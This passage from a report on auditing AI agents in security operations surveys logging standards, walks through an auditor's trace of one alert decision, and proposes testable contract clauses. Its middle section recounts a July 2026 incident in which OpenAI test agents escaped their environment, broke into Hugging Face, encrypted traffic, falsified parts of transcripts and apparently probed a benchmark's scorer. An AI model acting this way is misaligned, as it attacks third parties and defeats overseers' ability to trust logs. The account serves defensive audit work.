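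*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) comes closest to the policy layer. It specifies a system that intercepts each of an agent's actions before it runs. Errico's employer, the compliance company Vanta, gave the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in April 2026. An AARM system can allow, deny, modify or defer an action, or require further authorisation. It then writes a tamper-evident receipt that links the action to its context and outcome. These receipts suit closures and isolations well, but a false statement in a report that triggers no action might not get a receipt of its own.

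The open-source program halo-record saves an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain that anyone can check without a key, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. Because no key is needed, anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also rebuild the chain, and an auditor can detect this only if an earlier hash is stored elsewhere. Halo can also import records from OpenTelemetry and other sources, and it tags each record with its source. An auditor should trust an imported record only as much as the system it came from.

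| Approach | What it captures | What the SOC still has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Model calls and agent steps under common names | Content capture, policy decisions, tamper evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Events in an AI system, in a common structure | The choice of events, through its own risk assessment |
| M-26-14 | Security events on federal systems | A plan that includes the AI system's decisions |
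| AIUC-1 | Inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | Checks that the records exist for real decisions |
| AARM | Each action with its context, the policy decision and the outcome | Evidence for statements that lead to no action |
| halo-record | Tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals, in a hash chain | An outside witness, and a check for actions that bypass the recorder |

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

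In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several organisations tried to work out what the agents had done, and their reports show how hard this is when records are incomplete.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) replays 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 9 to 13 July. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had used an outside server as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent logs from that server and matched them with logs from its own platform. The 17,613 actions are therefore only those it could recover, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell from them how many there had been in total.

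Some of the logged evidence from the Hugging Face intrusion was unreadable because the agents had compressed and encrypted their traffic. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology company noze, reports that a simple scan found only 25% of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the encryption key. A SOC can avoid this problem with its own agents by saving each request before any software compresses or encodes it.

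The logs also made it hard to tell the attackers apart. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to OpenAI's transcripts, counted roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to OpenAI's incident report, many of the test workloads inside OpenAI had shared one credential for the software package server. A shared credential can't show which agent did what, so every run of a SOC agent should have its own credential and run number, and both should appear in each record.

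On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its logs. These matching identifiers connected the two companies' investigations.

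Copies held by outsiders helped fill in details. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that a security vendor had automatically collected 510 of the 544 objects that the agents left in two public repositories. These copies cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but they include the period when the agents were gaining higher privileges.

Wijk and colleagues had far better records, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but they still ran into limits. They report that a small fraction of the activity was missing, that they had to reconstruct timestamps, and that they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the material. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though OpenAI reports that no falsification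 attempt it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors read.

The investigators agree on much of what the agents did, but not on why they did it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning as well, so keeping the rationales didn't resolve the disagreement. Auditors who need a firm answer should ask what happened rather than why.

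### Tracing one decision

An auditor who wants to know how the SOC came to dismiss the alert on workstation-17 could work through these steps:

1. Start from the ticketing system and look up the decision record by ticket number. Starting from the log would miss any decision that nobody recorded.
2. Recompute the record's hash and check it against the root that the outside witness received on 12 October.
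3. Retrieve the model version, prompt and policy rules that were in force at the time, not the current ones.
4. Run the recorded request through the old policy rules. They are ordinary software, so they should give the same result again. Then confirm that the analyst had authority to approve the closure and did so before the ticket closed.
5. Read the raw responses before the rationale, and write down a verdict using only what was available that afternoon.
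6. Compare the model's draft with the responses. Look for claims that no log record supports and for log records that the draft left out.
7. Compare the tool calls with the SIEM's own query log, in case the agent ran a search that the record doesn't include.
8. Record separately whether the closure was permitted and whether it was justified by the evidence, then look for other closures with the same fault.

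In this case, an analyst gave the approval that the policy layer required, so the closure was permitted. But it was not justified, because the search had also returned record 4432, which showed an unsigned program contacting the domain. The model omitted that record, and the interface displayed only the three records that the model cited. The auditor does not need November's list of attackers' servers to reach this conclusion, and should not use it, because nobody at the SOC could have consulted it in October.

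The repair is an automatic comparison of cited and returned records, which would have caught the omission before the analyst saw the draft.

### Secrets, privacy and storage

A log with raw inputs and tool responses will contain passwords and access tokens, because security logs contain many of them. This makes the log a target for attackers and hard to share. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that publishing the agents' records might require removing credentials and details of exploitable flaws. Hugging Face analysed its logs with an open-weight model on its own machines, partly because hosted models refused to process the attack commands. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

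Deleting the secrets would remove useful evidence, since matching credentials linked the two investigations. A SOC can instead replace each secret with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only holders of a separate key can compute. The same token always gets the same fingerprint, so an investigator can follow the token across records without being able to use it.

Decision records contain personal data, such as which employee visited which site and when. If someone has a right to have their data erased, an append-only log seems to prevent it. The usual solution is to keep the content and a random number in a separate store and put only a hash of the two in the chain. The content and the number can then be deleted without breaking the chain.

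The random number is necessary because some values are easy to guess. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a single graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Sharif's draft standard also uses hashes of inputs and outputs to protect privacy. An auditor can use a hash to check that a copy of the input is genuine, but can't read record 4432 if the SOC kept only the hash.

Logging the text takes little storage. The full version of AIDA, the triage system with three roles, used about 37,000 tokens per alert, or roughly 150 kilobytes. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is about 1.5 gigabytes a day and 550 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The SIEM logs that the agent searched take up far more space. M-26-14 criticises the earlier federal rules for making agencies keep huge quantities of such data "without clear utility", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You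 Know* (2026). Saving only the records that each search returned is a compromise that needs little storage, but the auditor then can't run a new search over the same hour.

How long to keep the logs depends on how late an intrusion might be discovered. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs, and one to seven years for compliance logs. If an engineer files the raw tool responses as debugging logs, they will be deleted at least four weeks before the domain appears on the list. They belong with the compliance logs, next to the decision they support.

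Lawyers may want the records deleted sooner. Security Boulevard argues that logging creates knowledge, which brings duties with it. A SOC that still has record 4432 will struggle to claim that it had no sign of the intrusion. It should set the retention period before an incident, because deleting the record afterward could look like destroying evidence.

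## Writing an explainability requirement that can be tested

A buyer who writes "the system shall be explainable" into a contract has little basis for rejecting any system, because a system can comply by attaching a sentence of reasons to each output. People who ask for explainability also want different things. Some want a reason for the person a decision harms, some want a model simple enough to read, and others would accept evidence and records, or a low error rate.

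### A reason for the person affected

The case for explaining a decision to the person it affects holds even when the system is rarely wrong. An employee locked out by the system can't search the logs, and they can't dispute the lock if all they have is a 99% accuracy figure. If they are told that a login from Portugal caused it, they can reply that they were in Lisbon.

The reason has to be true, though. Rudin (2018) noted in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the GDPR did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU Court of Justice has since required an account of the procedure actually applied. But a true reason can still be selective. In the earlier two-feature example, removing either the rare domain or the unsigned program brings the score below the threshold, so an organisation could truthfully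 cite whichever is harder to contest.

Few SOC decisions harm a person directly, so this reading covers only a small part of the work.

### Models that people can read

Rudin would rather replace opaque models than explain them. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is convincing when the explanation is a small model that approximates a large one, but less so when it is a narrow statement about one case. For example, the statement that the score would have been 0.15 without the rare domain can be exactly true.

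She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, relies on more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on fixed data. Reading the models and correcting the data improved performance more.

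The evidence from security is mixed on whether interpretable models are less accurate. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, says the most interpretable detectors are 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate. It suggests having a readable model score every alert and using an opaque one only for a second check. Bhusal and colleagues also expect simple models to struggle with raw data such as system logs. But *Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification* (2025) reports that a fully interpretable detector found every previously unseen attack in one benchmark. A perfect score may only reflect a shortcut in the data, as it did for the VPN classifier, but an engineer can see the shortcut in a readable model.

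*Beyond Detection Accuracy* compared four models on traffic from connected devices. The table gives results from the paper's balanced test, with false alarms expressed per million harmless records. Random forest and XGBoost each combine 150 or more decision trees.

| Model | Attacks detected | False alarms per million | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.0% | 308,367 | 0.776 |
| Single decision tree | 97.2% | 9,718 | 0.981 |
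| Random forest | 96.9% | 2,269 | 0.983 |
| XGBoost | 97.2% | 4,605 | 0.984 |

The single tree raises twice as many false alarms as XGBoost at the same detection rate. Its F1 is almost as good as the best, which seems to support Rudin, but in a SOC the difference in false alarms matters far more than F1. The tree's readability is also debatable. Each verdict follows at most 20 yes-or-no questions, but the whole tree is probably too large for anyone to read. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability, so this dispute is hard to settle.

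Readable models can also take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a requirement that the deployer prove no such model exists, which is close to impossible. Her weaker proposal, which makes a better contract clause, would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A SOC could ask its vendor how many false alarms the black box and the interpretable model each produce at the same detection rate on the SOC's own data.

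No vendor could offer a readable equivalent of an agent that reads free-text logs and decides what to search for next. Cammarata's essay estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions in one language model have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but some of the reaction overstated. Even if the estimate is right, an analyst can't follow a catalogue of neurons from alert to verdict. The policy layer, however, can be readable. It might have a dozen rules, and it makes the final decision on whether a laptop goes offline.

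### Evidence and measured performance

*AI in control* (Loumachi, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines when an AI system's findings could count as audit evidence. The researchers analysed the binding "shall" and "must" provisions of six security laws and standards, and derived six criteria: traceability, explainability, evidence integrity, adaptability, action governance and reasoning. They class the reasons a language model gives as "surface rationales". They find that no type of AI model protects the integrity of its own evidence, so hashes and signatures have to come from outside the model. They conclude that authority depends on evidentiary guarantees rather than statistical accuracy.

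Bassill, whose company sells an on-premises AI security product, expects regulators to demand three things: reproducible decisions, a traceable model history and a named person with authority. He argues that the other two depend on reproducibility. That claim seems too strong, since stored records let an auditor trace a decision without rerunning the model.

Evidence is useful because it works for models nobody understands and lets an outsider disagree with the verdict. But a SOC could keep perfect records of a system that misses half of all attacks.

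Supporters of measured performance argue that a SOC wants fewer missed attacks, and that a good explanation doesn't undo a miss. Moosmann and colleagues also found that human analysts would fail a strict test of explanation. But suppliers choose the measure. Help Net Security's *How to evaluate AI SOC platforms and where Prophet AI leads* (2026), a product showcase, credits the product with a 96% reduction in false positives. A program that closed every alert would reduce them by 100% but miss every attack. Employees and investigators also can't learn from error rates what happened in a particular case.

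### What earlier lists leave out

Several sources list what an explainable security system should provide. *On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems* (Paredes, Teze and colleagues, 2021) calls for explanations that take account of time, abnormal events, the user's needs, contradictions in the data and uncertainty. It builds on an earlier proposal that designers ask who gives and receives an explanation, what makes it good, and when, where, how and why to give it. Bhusal and colleagues list stability, fidelity, robustness and usability. The Prophet showcase repeats seven areas that the analyst firm Gartner tells buyers to ask about, including which actions need approval and whether the system logs every query and piece of evidence.

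These lists are useful for prompting discussion, but a buyer can't fail a product for being insufficiently "human-centred". Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try to write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was and were unsure how to make the requirements measurable. When they checked the requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help anyone.

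*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) gives ten rules for wording requirements. A requirement should cover one thing, use measurable terms, and state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. One of the paper's weakest examples was a requirement for in-app explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were confusing, when to show an explanation or how to tell whether it had worked. The rules don't cover correctness, because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement meets a real need.

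### From a need to a clause

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) gives a general form: a system must be explainable for a target group G, in a context C, with respect to X, the thing that needs explaining. A security buyer also needs the harm and the check:

1. Name the output, such as a verdict, a factual claim or an action.
2. Name each person who needs something from it, what they need and by when.
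3. Describe what happens if the output is wrong and nobody notices.
4. Choose the cheapest check that would catch the error before it does serious harm.

Suppose an agent isolates an employee's laptop because an unsigned program on it contacted a rare domain. Four people have questions about that action.

| Person | Question | When | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is the laptop infected? | Within minutes | Log records beside each claim, including searches that found nothing |
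| Locked-out employee | Why can't I work, and who can fix it? | At once | A short notice and someone with authority to reconnect the laptop |
| Engineer | Will this mistake happen again? | Within days | The stored case, and a way to rerun it with one input changed |
| Incident investigator | What did the agent know, and who allowed this? | Months later | A complete decision record that nobody has altered |

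The same explanation wouldn't serve all four. The employee can do little with log records, and the investigator would get almost nothing from the notice sent to the employee. A feature attribution might help the engineer, who needs it only for the cases under study. Producing one for every case can be slow. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, explaining 5,000 records took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost but 701 seconds for the random forest.

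### Clauses for closing alerts

The agent in this specification may close alerts of approved types and isolate employee laptops, but it may not isolate servers. The numbers are starting points for a medium-sized SOC.

| Clause | Acceptance test | Evidence to keep | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent shall close an alert only if its report names a specific harmless cause and links each supporting statement to a record that a tool returned. | Reviewers check 100 closed test alerts. Every link opens the right record, and every cause follows from the records. | Reports, linked records, reviewers' marks | The same cause appears on unrelated alerts |
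| 2. Software outside the model shall send an alert to an analyst if the report leaves out a record that the agent's searches returned. | Testers add a contradictory record to each of 50 harmless cases. All 50 reach an analyst. | Lists of returned and cited records | Reports cite everything and discuss little of it |
| 3. The agent shall send an alert to an analyst if a log source required for that alert type is unavailable. | Testers switch off each source in turn. No affected alert closes. | Sensor status at the time of each search | Closures continue during a known outage |
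| 4. The agent shall close fewer than 1% of attacks for each technique named in the contract. | Staff replay 300 varied attacks per technique. The agent closes none. | Recordings, settings, all verdicts | A review of closed alerts finds an attack |
| 5. The agent shall close at least half of the harmless alerts of approved types. | The agent investigates 1,000 past alerts with confirmed harmless causes. It closes at least 500. | The alerts, their confirmed causes, all verdicts | The analysts' queue doesn't shrink |

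Clause 5 is necessary because an agent that escalated everything would pass the other four tests.

The test for clause 4 is stricter than the clause. An agent that misses 0.5% of attacks complies with the clause, but it would fail the test about 78% of the time, because 300 attempts usually include at least one miss. A supplier can reasonably ask for a larger sample that allows a few misses. Computing for 300 runs costs about $33 at AIDA's rate of about $0.11 per alert. Most of the expense is in making the 300 attacks differ in ways that matter.

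After acceptance, software does most of the checking, and people mainly review a random sample of live closures. That might mean 300 a month at 15 minutes each, or 75 hours. For a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the sample is about 0.1% of its alerts. The usual objection to checks is that they take more work than they save, and the software executive writing in TechRadar warns that layers of manual review can cancel the benefit of automation. That risk is greater for a small SOC. One with 20 alerts a day has only about 600 a month, so it would be reviewing half of them. At that volume, the agent should draft reports and leave closing alerts to analysts.

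### Clauses for isolating laptops

| Clause | Acceptance test | Evidence to keep | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. The policy layer shall refuse to isolate any device that is not on the SOC's list of employee laptops. | Testers request isolation of a server, an unlisted device and a server with a laptop's name. The layer refuses all three. | The list, the rules, every request and refusal | A server goes offline at the agent's request |
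| 7. The policy layer shall allow at most five isolations an hour and end each after four hours unless an analyst extends it. | Testers make six valid requests in an hour, then shut down the agent. The layer refuses the sixth, and the five laptops reconnect on time. | Times of requests, isolations and releases | The agent reaches the cap on an ordinary day |
| 8. Within five minutes of an isolation, the system shall tell the employee what it did, what event led to it, and whom to call for a review within 15 minutes. | Testers isolate 20 laptops. Every user gets the notice in time, and the person they call can reconnect the laptop. | Notices, delivery times, call records | Employees ask the helpdesk why their laptop is offline |

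Clause 6 uses a list of laptops instead of a list of protected servers, so a server that someone forgot to list stays connected. The notice in clause 8 has to go to a phone or appear on the laptop's screen, because an isolated laptop can't receive email.

Some argue that attacks now move too fast for such requirements. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026) reports that SentinelOne's agent investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in one weekend, each within minutes, and that it investigates nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), a commentary on AI adoption in SOCs, adds that organisations saw waiting as a choice to leave alerts uninvestigated.

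This is a good argument for letting the agent isolate a laptop without asking. The policy layer needs only a few lookups, and an analyst can review the decision afterwards. The argument is much weaker for closing alerts, because closing an alert doesn't stop an attack. If the agent can't find a harmless cause and no analyst has time to look, the alert should stay open, labelled "unresolved". SC Media's *As AI enters the SOC, evidence becomes more important than ever* similarly distinguishes the speed of an investigation from the certainty of its evidence.

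If an attacker reaches a server at 3 a.m., the agent can only call someone, and the attacker keeps working until that person answers. A SOC without night staff could approve automatic isolation in advance for a few servers it can tolerate losing.

Disclosed reasons can also help attackers. The 6G survey warns that explanations can reveal where a detector's decision boundary lies. Rudin's reply to a similar worry doesn't carry over well to security. She argues that people can game a system mainly because its designers measured the wrong thing, and that improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. But an attacker who learns that a detector treats new domains as suspicious can buy an old one and carry out the same attack.

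Each person should get only the information they need. The employee's notice can mention an unsigned program and give a phone number, without revealing the score, the threshold or the other signals. The investigator can see everything. If the SOC suspects the employee of stealing data, a named manager could approve delaying the notice, and the record should include the reason. Where the law entitles the employee to a fuller explanation, a person should prepare it.

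### Clauses for later review

| Clause | Acceptance test | Evidence to keep | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. The stored records shall let an outside reviewer establish what the agent knew, what it did and who or what authorised it. | A reviewer with no access to the agent or its supplier reconstructs 20 test decisions, each within an hour. | Full decision records, with hashes held by an outsider | The reviewer finds only a rationale |
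| 10. The system shall let an engineer rerun any stored case with one input changed. | Testers corrupt one input in each of 10 cases. An engineer who doesn't know which input finds it in at least nine. | Original and altered runs | Engineers reword the prompt until complaints stop |
| 11. After any change to the model, prompt, tools or rules, the agent shall only make recommendations until it passes tests 1 to 7 again. | The supplier installs a dummy update. The agent stops closing alerts and isolating laptops. | Version numbers with their test results | The log contains a version that nobody tested |

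Suppliers often refuse to reveal their models, and none of these clauses requires them to. The buyer tests the product's behaviour using its own alerts and a copy of its own tools, so a supplier that refuses the test is protecting something besides its model. In *Trust in AI SOC*, Rowe reports a vendor's observation that European buyers distrust headline accuracy figures and increasingly want to test products on their own data.

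Clause 11 does need the supplier's cooperation, because the buyer has to know when something changes. Bassill complains that hosted products update on the vendor's schedule and don't give customers a usable history. If a supplier won't announce its updates, the SOC can run the same 200 test alerts every night and stop automatic closures if the verdicts change more than they usually do between runs. This will miss small changes, and a large one could affect a day's alerts before anyone notices.

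### Clauses that only sound strict

| Wording | What would comply | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Provides reasoning for every decision" | An agent that writes "consistent with normal activity" on every closure | Clauses 1 and 2 |
| "Every action is traceable, auditable and overrideable" | A log of times and actions, with an override that takes a day | Clauses 7, 8 and 9 |
| "At least 99% accurate" | A program that closes every alert | Clauses 4 and 5 |
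| "A human approves critical actions" | An analyst who approves 200 requests without seeing the targets | Clause 6, and an approval screen that shows the target and its users |
| "Supplies SHAP values for every alert" | Attributions that change on every run | Clause 10 |

The second wording closely follows SentinelOne's announcement. The product may do all three things well, but a buyer who copied the phrase into a contract would have no deadline for the override and no list of what the log must contain.

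Adding a numerical threshold doesn't necessarily make a clause testable either. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations to see which quality measures would detect it. One established measure failed to detect a permuted explanation, and measures that reward simplicity gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones. A supplier could therefore meet a minimum score with a useless explanation. Before writing such a score into a contract, the buyer should damage a few explanations and confirm that the score gets worse.

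### What a buyer can relax

Small teams have the most to gain from automation but the least time for tests. The Help Net Security commentary describes a small team at Invisible Technologies that cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the equivalent of more than six full-time employees' work. These figures measure speed, so they don't show whether the team missed anything.

Such a team could relax clause 4 first. Replaying 60 attacks per technique instead of 300 takes less work, but can only rule out a miss rate above 5%. Customers of one supplier could also share a set of attacks, though a shared test won't show whether one customer's sensors are badly configured. The team can drop clause 10 if the supplier investigates errors itself, but then has to rely on the supplier's account of the cause. Clause 3 can exclude log sources that rarely affect the verdict, but an attack might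 appear only in one of them. Analysts can raise the cap in clause 7 during an outbreak, at the risk of isolating more healthy laptops.

Clauses 6 and 9 take little work and should stay. A team that can't carry out any version of clause 4 won't know how many alerts about real attacks the agent would close, so it should only let the agent draft reports.

Many teams plan to relax their checks as the agent builds a track record. PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity* reports a Sophos executive's view that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. Six months is long enough to find common mistakes on harmless alerts, but too short to learn much about how the agent handles attacks. At 20 alerts a day, an alert type produces 3,600 alerts in 180 days. If 0.01% of them are attacks, the expected number of attacks is 0.36, so the agent has probably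 never faced one. The team can then review fewer live closures of that type, but it should keep testing the agent on replayed attacks.
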